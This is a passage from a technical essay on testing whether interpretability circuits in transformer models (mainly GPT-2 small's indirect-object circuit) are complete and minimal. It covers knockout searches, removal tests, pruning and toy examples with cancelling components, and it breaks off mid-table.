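M∖K = (C∖K) ∪ (M∖C)

The incompleteness score measures the combined effect of adding all the omitted components to a damaged circuit. It can't isolate the effect of any one component, and if some help and others hurt, their effects can cancel.

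The obvious supplement is to knock out K, add the outside components to the circuit one at a time, and see which of them restores its score. For the IOI circuit, this means trying 118 outside heads for each K. Adding single heads would work if one head can stand in for what K removed, but it would fail in the three-path model, where one link of C₃ is useless without the other two. For that model, it is better to start from the full model without K and remove outside components one at a time, because losing any link in C₃ then breaks the behaviour. Removal has the opposite weakness, because it misses components that have substitutes of their own.

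### What a clean search leaves open

If a search finds no divergence between circuit and model, it rules out divergence only for the sets it tried. In the IOI study, the circuit looked complete when the team had tested only random sets and the classes of heads.

Random sampling at least gives a statistical bound on how many subsets fail. If ten random sets all pass, then at 95% confidence up to 26% of all subsets could still fail. Bringing that figure below 1% takes 299 passes in a row, and 1% of 67 million is still about 670,000 sets. The bound also doesn't show which sets fail, so it is little help if the failures are concentrated among small sets, which random draws rarely reach. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that criticises the test because too few samples of K make it unreliable. Following that work, they knock out the entire circuit instead, which needs no search.

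Greedy searches don't provide such a bound, but they are more likely to find a failure. They also tend to overstate its size, because the highest of several hundred noisy scores is likely to have been inflated by chance. Scoring the selected K again on new sentences removes this bias. An effect of 3.09 logits is far too large to be sampling noise, but the correction matters for a set that barely crosses the threshold.

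### Causal scrubbing

In *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the IOI team later wrote that they had come to regard causal scrubbing as a more robust way to validate circuits than their three criteria. Causal scrubbing needs no search over K, because it disturbs every path outside the proposed explanation at once.

Variengien's results vary widely between sentences, but he averaged over 100 sentences, so the standard errors are only about 6 percentage points. Chance can't explain the gap between the 50% that the model kept in his more lenient test and the 87% that the circuit kept in the original faithfulness test.

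Variengien offers two explanations for the difference. Resampled values do more damage than averages on this task, as in the experiments described earlier. Causal scrubbing also blocks connections that are missing from the circuit diagram, while the original test left them open. In the original test, the name movers could still receive the correct output of the induction heads directly. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from missing connections between heads already in the circuit, which a search over sets of heads could not have found.

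He concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to think, but not bad enough to make him strongly question the paper's claims. His co-authors hold a similar view. When asked under the companion post whether the circuit was incomplete, the team agreed that it was and pointed to the greedy results. They added that they could not explain differences between individual sentences, because all their experiments averaged over the full set. For example, they suspected that the object matters. A dog might plausibly receive a bone, while "decided to give a kiss" makes a human name more likely. Additional components would have to carry that information. They expected the circuit for each kind of sentence to be a variation on the one they had described.

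Causal scrubbing isn't guaranteed to reject false or incomplete hypotheses either, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns. A bad score, like the IOI circuit's, is therefore more informative than a good one, and the same is true of the search over K.

### Class knockouts since 2025

Later researchers have often kept the class knockouts, which take little compute and are easy to interpret, and some have dropped the rest of the search. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences, for between 1 and 100 passes through the data, and looked for a new circuit at each stage. The circuits were extremely faithful; after three passes, the model scored 11.56 and its circuit 11.50. To test completeness, they knocked out one whole class at a time.

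The original IOI circuit also did well on class knockouts, so this test can't rule out the kind of failure the greedy search found in that circuit. High faithfulness can't rule it out either, since the naive circuit came within 3% of the model's score and was clearly incomplete. Chhabra and colleagues found that further training made the model better at compensating for the loss of head 9.9, and they suggest that it may have gained backup heads. As a model gains backup heads, its score without knockouts becomes a weaker guide to what a circuit leaves out.

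Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, ran the fuller set of tests on a larger model, Gemma-2 9B. They gave it sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and studied how it learned to answer 3+3 with 7. Their circuit has 18 heads in three classes. One class detects that the answers in the examples are wrong, another carries the "+1" to the new sum, and the third finalizes the output. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its output on ordinary sums.

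The score is the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, so a *lower* score means the model does the unusual task better. The model scored −1.26 on the off-by-one prompts and 7.17 on ordinary ones, and the circuit alone scored 0.56 on the off-by-one prompts. The circuit therefore recovers 78.4% of the distance between the model's two scores. But 0.56 is above zero, so on average the circuit alone slightly favours the ordinary answer. The incompleteness score is already 1.82 before anything is knocked out (K = ∅).

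Ye and colleagues then knocked out random, greedily chosen and whole-class sets of heads. For most sets, the model then did a little better than the circuit at the off-by-one task, which suggests that some heads outside the circuit help. The two scores rose and fell together, though, and they call the circuit "partially complete". Knocking out all the heads in either of the first two classes returned both the circuit and the model to ordinary addition. This agrees with the roles they had assigned to those classes and indicates that the model has no full replacement for either.

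They then added each of the other 654 heads to the circuit in turn, a step Niels and Iván had found missing from the original test. Seven heads changed the faithfulness percentage by more than 1.5 points. Six raised it by between 1.67 and 3.13 points each, and one, head 36.6, lowered it by 3.44. The circuit recovered 89% with the six helpful heads included and 82% with all seven.

The original search missed these seven heads because it kept only heads whose direct effect on the output was more than 2%. Each head's effect also depended on which other heads were in the circuit. The six helpful heads added about 13 points in total when tested one at a time, but 11 when added together, and head 36.6 lowered performance twice as much in the enlarged circuit as in the original. Adding heads one at a time to an intact circuit would also miss a pure backup, which has no effect while the component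 it replaces is still running.

Class knockouts have an advantage over greedy search when many components share a function. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, from a few examples in the prompt. About twenty heads write the class of each example sentence onto its label. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and knocking out six of them did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. A greedy search that adds one head at a time therefore has almost no signal to guide it, while knocking out the whole group can show what the heads do together.

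These knockouts compare the damaged model with the intact one, so they don't produce incompleteness scores. But Gao and Gao took two precautions that would also improve a search over K. They compared each named set with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and they used a fresh draw of prompts to confirm every set they had selected.

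## Testing completeness by removing the whole circuit

Many later papers replace the search over K with a single experiment. The experiment knocks out the whole circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and tests whether the behaviour disappears. If the model can still do the task, components outside the circuit must be doing it, so the circuit is incomplete.

This removal test is one case of the search. Setting K = C leaves nothing of the circuit, so the incompleteness score becomes

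|F(∅) − F(M∖C)|

where F(∅) is the score with every component knocked out. On the IOI task F(∅) should be close to zero, because averaged outputs favour neither name. The test therefore asks whether the model without the circuit does any better than a model with no working components. It needs only two evaluations, however large the circuit is. But it checks only one of the circuit's exponentially many subsets.

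The whole circuit is a good choice of subset to remove. In the three-path model, removing the proposed circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ leaves C₃ running, so the model scores 1 while F(∅) is 0. This difference shows that the proposed circuit omits C₃. The test will detect any omitted components that can do the task on their own.

### Formulas and results

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the whole circuit rather than randomly sampled subsets K, because random sampling is unreliable, as it proved to be for the IOI circuit. They then measure the model's accuracy on the task, which should be no better than guessing if the circuit is complete.

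They also built this aim into DiscoGP, a method that learns which weights and edges to keep. Its training objective favours small circuits that reproduce the model's answers and whose removal leaves the model giving every candidate answer equal probability. They compared it with ACDC on GPT-2 small, using zeros for knockouts:

| Task | Method | Accuracy of circuit alone | Accuracy of model without circuit |
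|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 98.5% | 0.31% |

The first two tasks offer two answers each, so guessing gives 50%. ACDC's IOI circuit therefore passes the removal test even though it can't do the task. It would fail under the 2022 definition, because the gap between circuit and model is already large when K is empty. ACDC normally selects edges using resampled values, so using zeros puts it at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues write that models still perform adequately without the circuits that earlier methods find, but their figures for ACDC give little support for this.

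The agreement results show why the formula measures how far the damaged model is from F(∅), not just how low it scores. A model that gets 26% on a two-way choice is wrong much more often than chance, so it must still be using information about the right answer. If a fully knocked-out model scores 50%, the DiscoGP circuit is 24 points from the ideal and the ACDC circuit only 4.6.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the result on a scale:

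Completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The numerator is the incompleteness score at K = C, apart from its sign. A value of 1 means that removing the circuit made no difference, and 0 means that the model's performance fell to F(∅). Confusingly, a perfect circuit has a "completeness" of 0. Arora and colleagues use the same convention, as does *RelP* (2025), which introduces a faster way to find circuits.

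Marks and colleagues built circuits from features extracted with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. They tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that removing a few features eliminated the model's performance, while removing neurons had the same effect only when they removed hundreds.

Many more features were needed to perform the task than to disrupt it. Circuits of just under 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on average, but one 86-node circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", recovered only 21% of it. A circuit containing only the few most important features could therefore pass the removal test and still account for very little of the model's performance.

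### Necessary, sufficient and complete

The removal test establishes that a circuit is *necessary*, which is a weaker property than completeness. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, define the terms as follows:

- A circuit is necessary if removing it from the model removes the behaviour.
- A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal set of components, which can be empty. This is close to faithfulness.
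- A circuit is complete if it contains every part of the model that affects the behaviour under at least one knockout of other parts.

A component that carries out one indispensable step is necessary but not sufficient, while one of two redundant paths is sufficient but not necessary. A complete circuit is both necessary and sufficient, but a circuit can meet both conditions and still be incomplete.

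For example, suppose the model with two redundant paths, C₁ and C₂, also has a component s that supplies the input to both. A researcher finds s and C₁ but misses C₂, and proposes the circuit C = {s} ∪ C₁.

| K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All of C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of C₁, but not s | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit does the task alone, so it is sufficient. Removing it also removes s, which leaves C₂ without input, so the circuit is necessary too. The second path shows up only when the K being removed doesn't include s. The removal test therefore detects an omitted path that works independently of the circuit, but misses one that needs input from the circuit. This is a serious limitation in a transformer, where later components take input from almost everything before them.

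Chang and Bergen looked for weights that reproduce bigram predictions, which are guesses about the next token based only on the current one. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce predictions that had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions. Removing those weights badly damaged the full model's predictions. Chang and Bergen describe the weights as sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for reasonable next-token predictions, but possibly incomplete, because other weights might also be able to make bigram predictions.

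### Passing with a few indispensable parts

A single component can sometimes nearly pass this test by itself. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP layer lowered the IOI score from 3.56 to roughly −1, reversing its sign. If a tester proposed this layer as the whole IOI circuit and only checked whether the model could still do the task without it, the circuit would pass. The formula is a little stricter, because a score of −1 still differs from F(∅), which is about zero.

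The damage probably has little to do with IOI in particular. Chang and Bergen found that the first MLP layer holds more of the bigram weights than any other layer, and that without these weights the models repeat a single frequent token. A model in that state can't pick out Mary or do any other language task. The bigram weights still aren't an IOI circuit, since a prediction based only on the word "to" can't depend on which names are in the sentence.

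A few edges can have a similar effect. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, identified three that form a chain from the input, through the first MLP layer and head 10.7, to the output. Replacing any one with zeros left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but replacing any two cut it to between 31% and 32%.

This helps to explain another of their results. They trained two IOI circuits to overlap as little as possible, and the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96. Each circuit scored 100% alone, and the model scored about 46% with either one removed, so both passed the removal test. But they had found the three-edge chain by intersecting many such circuits, and deleting the chain from circuits like these lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. If both circuits contain the chain, removing either would make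 the model fail the task regardless of what the circuit's other thousand or so edges do. The test would then provide almost no evidence about those edges.

Removing a circuit piece by piece can show whether losing a small part of it is enough to break the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the edges of circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and removes them cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked. In all four models tested, from GPT-2 to models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, removing 20 edges cut faithfulness below 0.1, although the circuits that could do the task were often large. Once faithfulness has collapsed, removing several hundred more edges can't show whether the circuit is complete.

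### Controls

The most useful control is to check that unrelated abilities survive the removal. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of GPT-2 models that express particular facts, such as that a café is a restaurant. They warn that a search aimed only at suppressing those facts may find parts that are critical to all knowledge, or to all coherent language. They therefore also required the model without those parts to retain other facts and its predictions on ordinary text.

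They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which goes up as the model assigns less probability to the correct word. These are their results for facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings:

| Parts removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Selected neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |

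Removing the neurons damaged more than the target facts, as the other two columns show, while removing the selected weights did almost no wider damage. The neurons look better when judged by the target facts alone.

The random weights in the last row are a different control, equal in number to the selected weights. Chang and Bergen made a similar comparison and found that removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution across the model had almost no effect. Statistical versions of the removal test extend this idea. But a random comparison shows only that the removed parts matter more than most, not that they matter for the task in question. GPT-2 small's first MLP layer would easily pass such a test, because knocking out any other single MLP layer hardly reduces performance on IOI.

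Another option is to exclude the most general parts of the model. Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of the layers, because earlier layers may encode basic linguistic features that any knowledge depends on. Marks and colleagues scored their circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because early features respond to specific words, which may not recur in the test sentences. This restriction should also stop a circuit from passing just because it includes the first MLP layer.

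The knockout value also affects how hard the test is. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros as the strictest choice, because averaged or resampled values may let information about the task through. On IOI prompts, they found that the signals on the model's edges barely changed when they resampled from a prompt with one name altered (a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts are nearly identical and the small difference between the signals may be the information that matters. Zeros make it harder for a circuit to work alone, but they make the removal test easier to pass, because they also delete constants that the rest of the model relies on. To make both tests demanding, a tester should repeat the removal with averages or resampled values.

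None of these controls would detect the missing path in the example with s if s served only that task. Unrelated abilities would survive, and random removals would do less harm. An additional test that takes little compute is to remove the whole circuit except for one component, and repeat this for each component in turn. Sparing s would let C₂ work again, so the model would score 1 and the circuit 0. For 26 heads, this adds 26 sets and 52 evaluations, one of the model and one of the circuit for each set. The test would still miss a path that needs two or more of the circuit's components, so the wider search is still needed.

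### Choosing between removal and search

It makes sense to run the removal test first, because it takes little compute and a clear failure is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete. For a circuit with thousands of edges, it may also be the only practical test of completeness. If the goal is to disable a behaviour, necessity is the property that matters, provided the model keeps its other abilities.

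The search is the better test when the goal is to claim that a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, or to predict what the model will do when only part of the circuit is damaged. Removing the whole circuit doesn't show the effects of partial damage.

Papers that call a circuit "complete" should say which test they mean and, if they searched, which sets they tried. For example, Arora and colleagues report near-perfect completeness, but this leaves open whether the model has other components that depend on the circuit's neurons. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe several circuits with little overlap as complete for the same task, which is possible in the removal sense. But a reader who has the 2022 definition in mind would think each circuit contains everything the model uses, which is hard to believe of two circuits that share only 4% of their edges.

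## Testing minimality by removing components from the circuit

A complete circuit can still contain components that do nothing. The obvious way to find them is to run the circuit alone, knock out one component v as well, and see whether the score moves:

|F(C∖{v}) − F(C)|

With K empty, the minimality score measures the effect of removing v alone from the circuit. Computing it for every head in the IOI circuit takes only 27 evaluations, one for the intact circuit and one with each head removed. A large value shows that the circuit needs v when its other components are present. A value near zero is ambiguous, because v may do nothing or another component may compensate for its removal.

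In the model with two redundant paths, take C = C₁ ∪ C₂ with three links in each path. All six links score 0, so discarding every link that scores 0 would remove the whole circuit. Discarding one link at a time and re-scoring after each removal is better but still loses one of the paths. If the first link removed is from C₁, the other two links of C₁ still score 0 and are removed too, while every link of C₂ now scores 1 and stays. This leaves only C₂, which is faithful but incomplete.

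### Finding a K for each component

This is why the 2022 definition lets the tester knock out a set K first. The test goes like this:

1. Choose a component v and a set K of other components in the circuit.
2. Knock out K and everything outside the circuit, and record F(C∖K).
3. Knock out v as well, and record F(C∖(K ∪ {v})).
4. Take the absolute difference, which is the minimality score of v for this K.
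5. If the score is small, try another K.

The full model never runs in this test. These are some of the results when v is a link of C₁:

| K | Score before removing v | Score after | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One link of C₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All of C₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One link of C₂ and another link of C₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues use K = C₂ in their proof that the circuit is minimal, but breaking a single link of C₂ is enough. K can also be too large, as in the last row, where it already breaks both paths and removing v has no further effect. Of the 32 possible sets K, the seven that break C₂ and leave the rest of C₁ intact give a score of 1.

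### The 26 heads

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues published the K they used for each head, along with the circuit's score before and after removing the head. The table below shows eight of the 26 rows, with each minimality score also given as a share of the model's 3.56:

| Head v | Class | K | Before | After | Minimality score | Share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37% |
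| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 5.9 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.74 | 21% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

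Head 5.5 is one of four induction heads. With the other three removed, the circuit scores 2.12. Removing 5.5 as well lowers the score to 0.97, so the head's minimality score is 2.12 − 0.97 = 1.15. Head 0.1 has the highest minimality score of the circuit's 26 heads.

K is usually the rest of the head's own class, but for two of the induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, it is the pair of negative name movers. Removing that pair raises the circuit's score to 4.07, so the score has further to fall when an induction head is also removed.

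For most of the backup heads, K grows from one row of the table to the next. The circuit scores 2.11 with the three name movers removed. Removing heads 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in that order then lowers the score to 0.81, and each head's value is the drop that follows its removal. These values depend on the order of removal, so head 10.10, which has a value of 0.23 when removed first, might have had a different value if removed last.

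Removing 9.6 raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a rise counts towards keeping the head in the circuit just as a fall would. The score may rise because other heads adjust. In the full model, knocking out all three name movers makes the negative heads less harmful, and 10.7 even starts to help. This result shows that 9.6 influences the circuit's score, but showing that it helps with the task would require a K for which removing it lowers the score. Papers that publish minimality scores should therefore report whether each removal raised or lowered the circuit's score.

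The share column can also mislead because it divides by the intact model's score, even when the damaged circuit's score was already much lower. Head 8.10 accounts for 22% of the intact model's 3.56, but 76% of the 1.01 that remained in the damaged circuit. For head 9.0, the corresponding figures are 1% and 9%.

### Two scores for the intact circuit

K is empty in the row for 9.9, so that row's "before" value should be the intact circuit's score. The value is the 2.62 mentioned earlier, but the faithfulness gap in the main text implies a score of 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the 0.48 difference.

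One of the two scores may belong to an older version of the circuit, though nothing confirms this. Wang and colleagues reported 28 heads in an abstract on the ICLR conference site and 26 in the later version, so the circuit changed at some point. The procedure might also have differed between the two experiments, since Miller and colleagues found that small changes, such as the number of sentences in the average, shift this circuit's score. Sampling noise seems less likely, because two separate samples of 100 sentences would typically differ by only about 0.15 if the circuit's logit difference varies between sentences about as much as the model's. The code release, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, includes a notebook for the minimality test, so someone could recompute the table to check.

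The discrepancy directly affects only one of the 26 scores. If the intact circuit really scored 3.10 and the "after" value were still 2.26, head 9.9's minimality score would be 0.84 instead of 0.36. The other 25 scores each compare two damaged circuits, so they remain valid as long as both values in each row come from the same run.

Whether the intact circuit scores 2.62 or 3.10 matters more for judging whether the search for K was necessary. The row for 2.2 starts from a circuit that lacks only 4.11 and scores 1.75. Measured against 2.62, removing 4.11 alone lowers the score by 0.87, close to the 0.97 drop when 2.2 has already been removed, so the simple test would have been enough for 4.11. For the negative head 11.10, the answer depends on which intact score is right. The circuit scores 3.13 without it, which is 0.51 above 2.62 but only 0.03 above 3.10.

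### What the choice of K costs

Wang and colleagues say that every head has a nontrivial impact, of at least 1% of the original logit difference. They don't derive the 1% from anything, and it may just describe their lowest scores. Two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, score lowest, each at 0.45 − 0.41 = 0.04, or 1.1% of the original logit difference. Both values are rounded to two decimals, so the true difference could be from 0.03 to 0.05, or 0.8% to 1.4%, which leaves it unclear whether these heads reach 1%.

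A low threshold is especially risky when the tester can choose K. Each of the 26 heads has 2²⁵ possible sets, or about 34 million, and only one has to show a large enough effect. Suppose removing a head raises the score on some sentences and lowers it on others, with no effect on average. If the standard error of the measured difference is 1% of the model's score, a single K has about a 32% chance of showing an effect of 1% or more. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one shows such an effect is 98%.

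Larger samples would fix the noise, but a head that plays no part in the task may still have a small but real effect once the circuit is badly damaged, because most components in a transformer feed into many later ones. The test can't distinguish such a head from a true backup, which also matters only after damage.

A tester can check the minimality test by adding a head from outside the circuit and computing its minimality score. Ye and colleagues computed this score, with K empty, when they added outside heads to their Gemma circuit one at a time. Seven of those heads would count as necessary at a 1.5% threshold, even without a search over K. If many outside heads of GPT-2 small passed at 1%, passing would be weak evidence that the heads inside the IOI circuit are necessary.

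Choosing K by a rule fixed in advance, such as "the rest of the head's class", and scoring it on new sentences would also help. A threshold based on comparing components with random edges could be better justified than a round number.

### Pruning to a stated tolerance

A stricter test omits K and uses a tolerance, set in advance, for how far the circuit may differ from the model. The tester removes one component at a time, leaving it out if the circuit stays within the tolerance and restoring it otherwise. The process ends when removing any one of the remaining components would push the circuit outside the tolerance.

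Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, used this approach on a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits numerical data. The model's encoder reads the data points, and the model then writes the formula one symbol at a time. They looked for the heads and MLP blocks in the encoder that make the model write a particular operator, such as a sine, a logarithm or a plus sign.

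Their main score is top-k accuracy, the share of equations for which the right operator is among the model's k highest-ranked symbols, with k running from 1 to 3. If F stands for this accuracy, their definitions are:

- **Faithful:** |F(M) − F(C)| ≤ δ_f
- **Complete:** F(M∖C) ≤ δ_c
- **Minimal:** |F(M) − F(C∖{v})| ≥ δ_f for every v in C

They chose the values of δ_f (0.1) and δ_c (0.25) empirically. They also ran a version that uses the operator's logit score instead of accuracy. Completeness here refers to the removal test from the previous section.

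The minimality formula compares the circuit without component v to the model, whereas the 2022 formula compares it to the circuit before the removal. Under the minimality formula, v counts as necessary if removing it pushes the circuit outside the tolerance, even if v contributes little. Suppose the model scores 0.73 and the circuit 0.65. If removing v lowers the circuit's score to 0.62, the gap from the model becomes 0.11 and v counts as necessary, although it contributes only 0.03. The same contribution would not be enough in a circuit that started at 0.73. Whether a component counts as necessary therefore depends on how much of the tolerance earlier removals have used up.

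As printed, the formula is also too strict. It requires a drop of 0.1 at every k, but a circuit stops being faithful as soon as it fails at one k. A component that affects only the first-ranked symbol would therefore make the circuit non-minimal, even though removing it would make the circuit unfaithful. Requiring the drop for at least one k would make the definitions consistent.

The result of pruning depends on the order in which components are removed, so Van Breda and Acar first ran an evolutionary search called PATCHES. It tried 40 candidate circuits in each of 250 generations, favouring small circuits and penalizing those that fell short of the target score. They then pruned the best candidate one component at a time, which rarely removed anything more. They used 100 equations per operator for the search and another 400 to test whether the circuit still worked on new ones.

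They found 28 circuits, covering eight operators and several combinations of score and knockout value, and judged that 13 met all three criteria. One of the clearest successes was a 57-component sine circuit. The full model and the circuit alone always ranked sine among their top three symbols, while the model without the circuit never did. Some other circuits had little chance of passing. With resampled knockouts, a fully knocked-out model still ranked addition in its top three 99% of the time, so removing a circuit was unlikely to bring that below 25%.

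The evidence for minimality is weaker than it appears from the count of 13. The paper gives no minimality scores, on the grounds that the search enforces minimality. But the search enforced it only on the 100 discovery equations, and a component that was barely necessary there might be unnecessary on the other 400.

Two logarithm circuits show how much passing depends on the score used. One, with 47 components, passed all three criteria when scored by logits, but it never ranked the logarithm first on the new equations, although the model did so 31% of the time. Pruning by logits had removed something needed to rank the logarithm first. The other, with 50 components, passed when scored by accuracy, even though it ranked the logarithm first 66% of the time. That is 35 points above the model, and the tolerance was 10, so in practice only scoring too far below the model seems to have counted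 as a failure.

The circuits were also large, containing 40% to 78% of the encoder's components, compared with 18% of GPT-2 small's heads in the IOI circuit. Van Breda and Acar attribute this to the model's vocabulary of about 20 symbols, which they think forces it to spread each operator over many components. A circuit can be minimal in the sense that it has no spare component and still contain most of the network.

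### When pruning gets stuck

Van Breda and Acar also ran pruning without the evolutionary search. They started from the whole encoder and swept back and forth through it, layer by layer, until they could remove no more components. Pruning alone produced a larger circuit than PATCHES in 22 of 24 comparisons, and its circuits averaged 83 components, compared with 66 for PATCHES.

For cosine, with averages as the knockout value and accuracy as the score, pruning alone stopped at 75 components and PATCHES at 61. Each circuit ranked the cosine first on 87% of the new equations, compared with 95% for the model. Both methods stopped because no single removal was acceptable, so testing components one at a time can't show that the 75-component circuit is much larger than necessary. Removing a component early can make others indispensable that the tester could have dropped in a different order.

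A shortcut that tests each component only once did worse. Van Breda and Acar knocked out each component of the full model separately, ranked the components by effect, and then restored them in that order to a fully knocked-out model. For sine, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the circuit became faithful only after almost all the components were restored. The effect of removing a component from an otherwise intact model was a poor guide to whether a small circuit needs it.

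A search can also stop because it runs out of computing time. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a search for removable neurons in a 2,488-neuron model wired like a real ventral nerve cord. When the search removed neurons in bundles of three and was limited to 150 evaluations, it found just one removable neuron at all five tolerances tested. The budget ran out before the search could complete its first step, which required scoring 2,416 neurons. A different configuration gave results that varied with the tolerance, as expected. Anyone who reports that no more components can be removed should say whether the search tried them all.

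Thorough pruning keeps only one of two redundant paths. In the IOI study, the naive circuit of 13 heads has a faithfulness gap of about 0.1. A tolerance of 0.46, the full circuit's gap, would therefore let pruning remove at least half of the 26 heads, including all eight backups. Pruning is reasonable for finding a compact circuit that does the task, but not for keeping every component the model can fall back on.

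### Components that cancel

Both tests remove components singly, so both can miss a group that is useless as a whole. Niels and Iván demonstrate this with their toy model in which node A does the whole task and the constant outputs of two other nodes, +1 and −1, cancel. With zeros as the knockout value, the scores are:

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | 1 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 0 |
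| A | 1 |

Removing any one node from the full circuit lowers the score from 1 to 0, so all three nodes get the highest possible minimality score with K empty. The circuit passes the 2022 test, and pruning to any reasonable tolerance would keep all three nodes. Yet {A} does the task equally well and is also complete and minimal. If the other two nodes cancelled imperfectly and added a little noise, {A} would be more faithful than the three-node circuit.

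The verdict reverses if the researcher draws the same computation as a different graph. Suppose a single node O replaces the pair and outputs their sum, which is always zero. Removing O never changes anything, whether or not A is present, so the circuit {A, O} isn't minimal. Splitting O into two nodes makes an unnecessary part look essential, even though one would expect a more detailed graph to expose such parts.

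Niels and Iván also consider keeping the pair separate and adding a node Σ that passes on the sum of the two outputs. They argue that Σ has a low minimality score because removing it removes the whole pair and does no harm. That is true when K is empty. But if K contains the −1 node, removing K leaves Σ passing on an uncancelled +1, and the circuit scores 0. Removing Σ as well blocks the error and brings the score back to 1, so Σ has a minimality score of 1 under the 2022 definition. Σ counts as necessary only because K can be chosen freely, and this choice of K creates an error that Σ transmits. The sign of the change again reveals the problem, because removing Σ raises the score.

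As in the completeness test, replacing knocked-out outputs with their averages would solve the problem in this example, but not in one where the pair's outputs vary from sentence to sentence and still cancel each other.

Niels and Iván conclude that the minimality score should apply to every subset of the circuit, not just single nodes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a similar example of a three-component circuit that breaks if any single component is removed but still works if a particular two are removed together.

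For a group S, the score would be |F(C∖(K ∪ S)) − F(C∖K)|, and the circuit would pass if, for every S, some K made the score large. This rule gives sensible answers in both toy models. The cancelling pair fails because removing it doesn't change F, whether or not A is present, while each of the two redundant paths passes because removing it changes F once the other is gone. But a full test would have to assign every component to S, to K or to neither, which gives about 2.5 trillion combinations for the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Testing only the 325 pairs would be far more practical, but it would miss larger groups that cancel.

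## Which sense of "smallest" a search can guarantee

Most circuit searches use a fixed pass condition, such as a faithfulness gap of at most 0.5 logits, and look for a small circuit that meets it. Researchers often call the result "minimal", but the word can mean several things. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four degrees of minimality. They took the weakest from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A circuit that passes is:

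- **quasi-minimal** if there is at least one component whose removal makes it fail
- **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it fail
- **subset-minimal** if removing any group of one or more components makes it fail
- **cardinally minimal** if no passing circuit in the model has fewer components

Each degree implies the ones above it in the list, provided the empty circuit fails. The 2022 minimality score doesn't fit on this scale because it has no pass condition and lets the tester remove other components from the circuit before testing a given one.

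### Six components and an XOR

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the degrees with a toy model that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Six components feed an XOR (written ⊕), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The XOR of two equal bits is 0, so v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and the model outputs x₂. A knocked-out component outputs 0. A circuit passes if it outputs x₂ for every combination of the two bits.

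| Circuit | Effect of removing components | Highest degree reached |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Fails without any one of v₁ to v₅, but passes without v₆ | Quasi-minimal |
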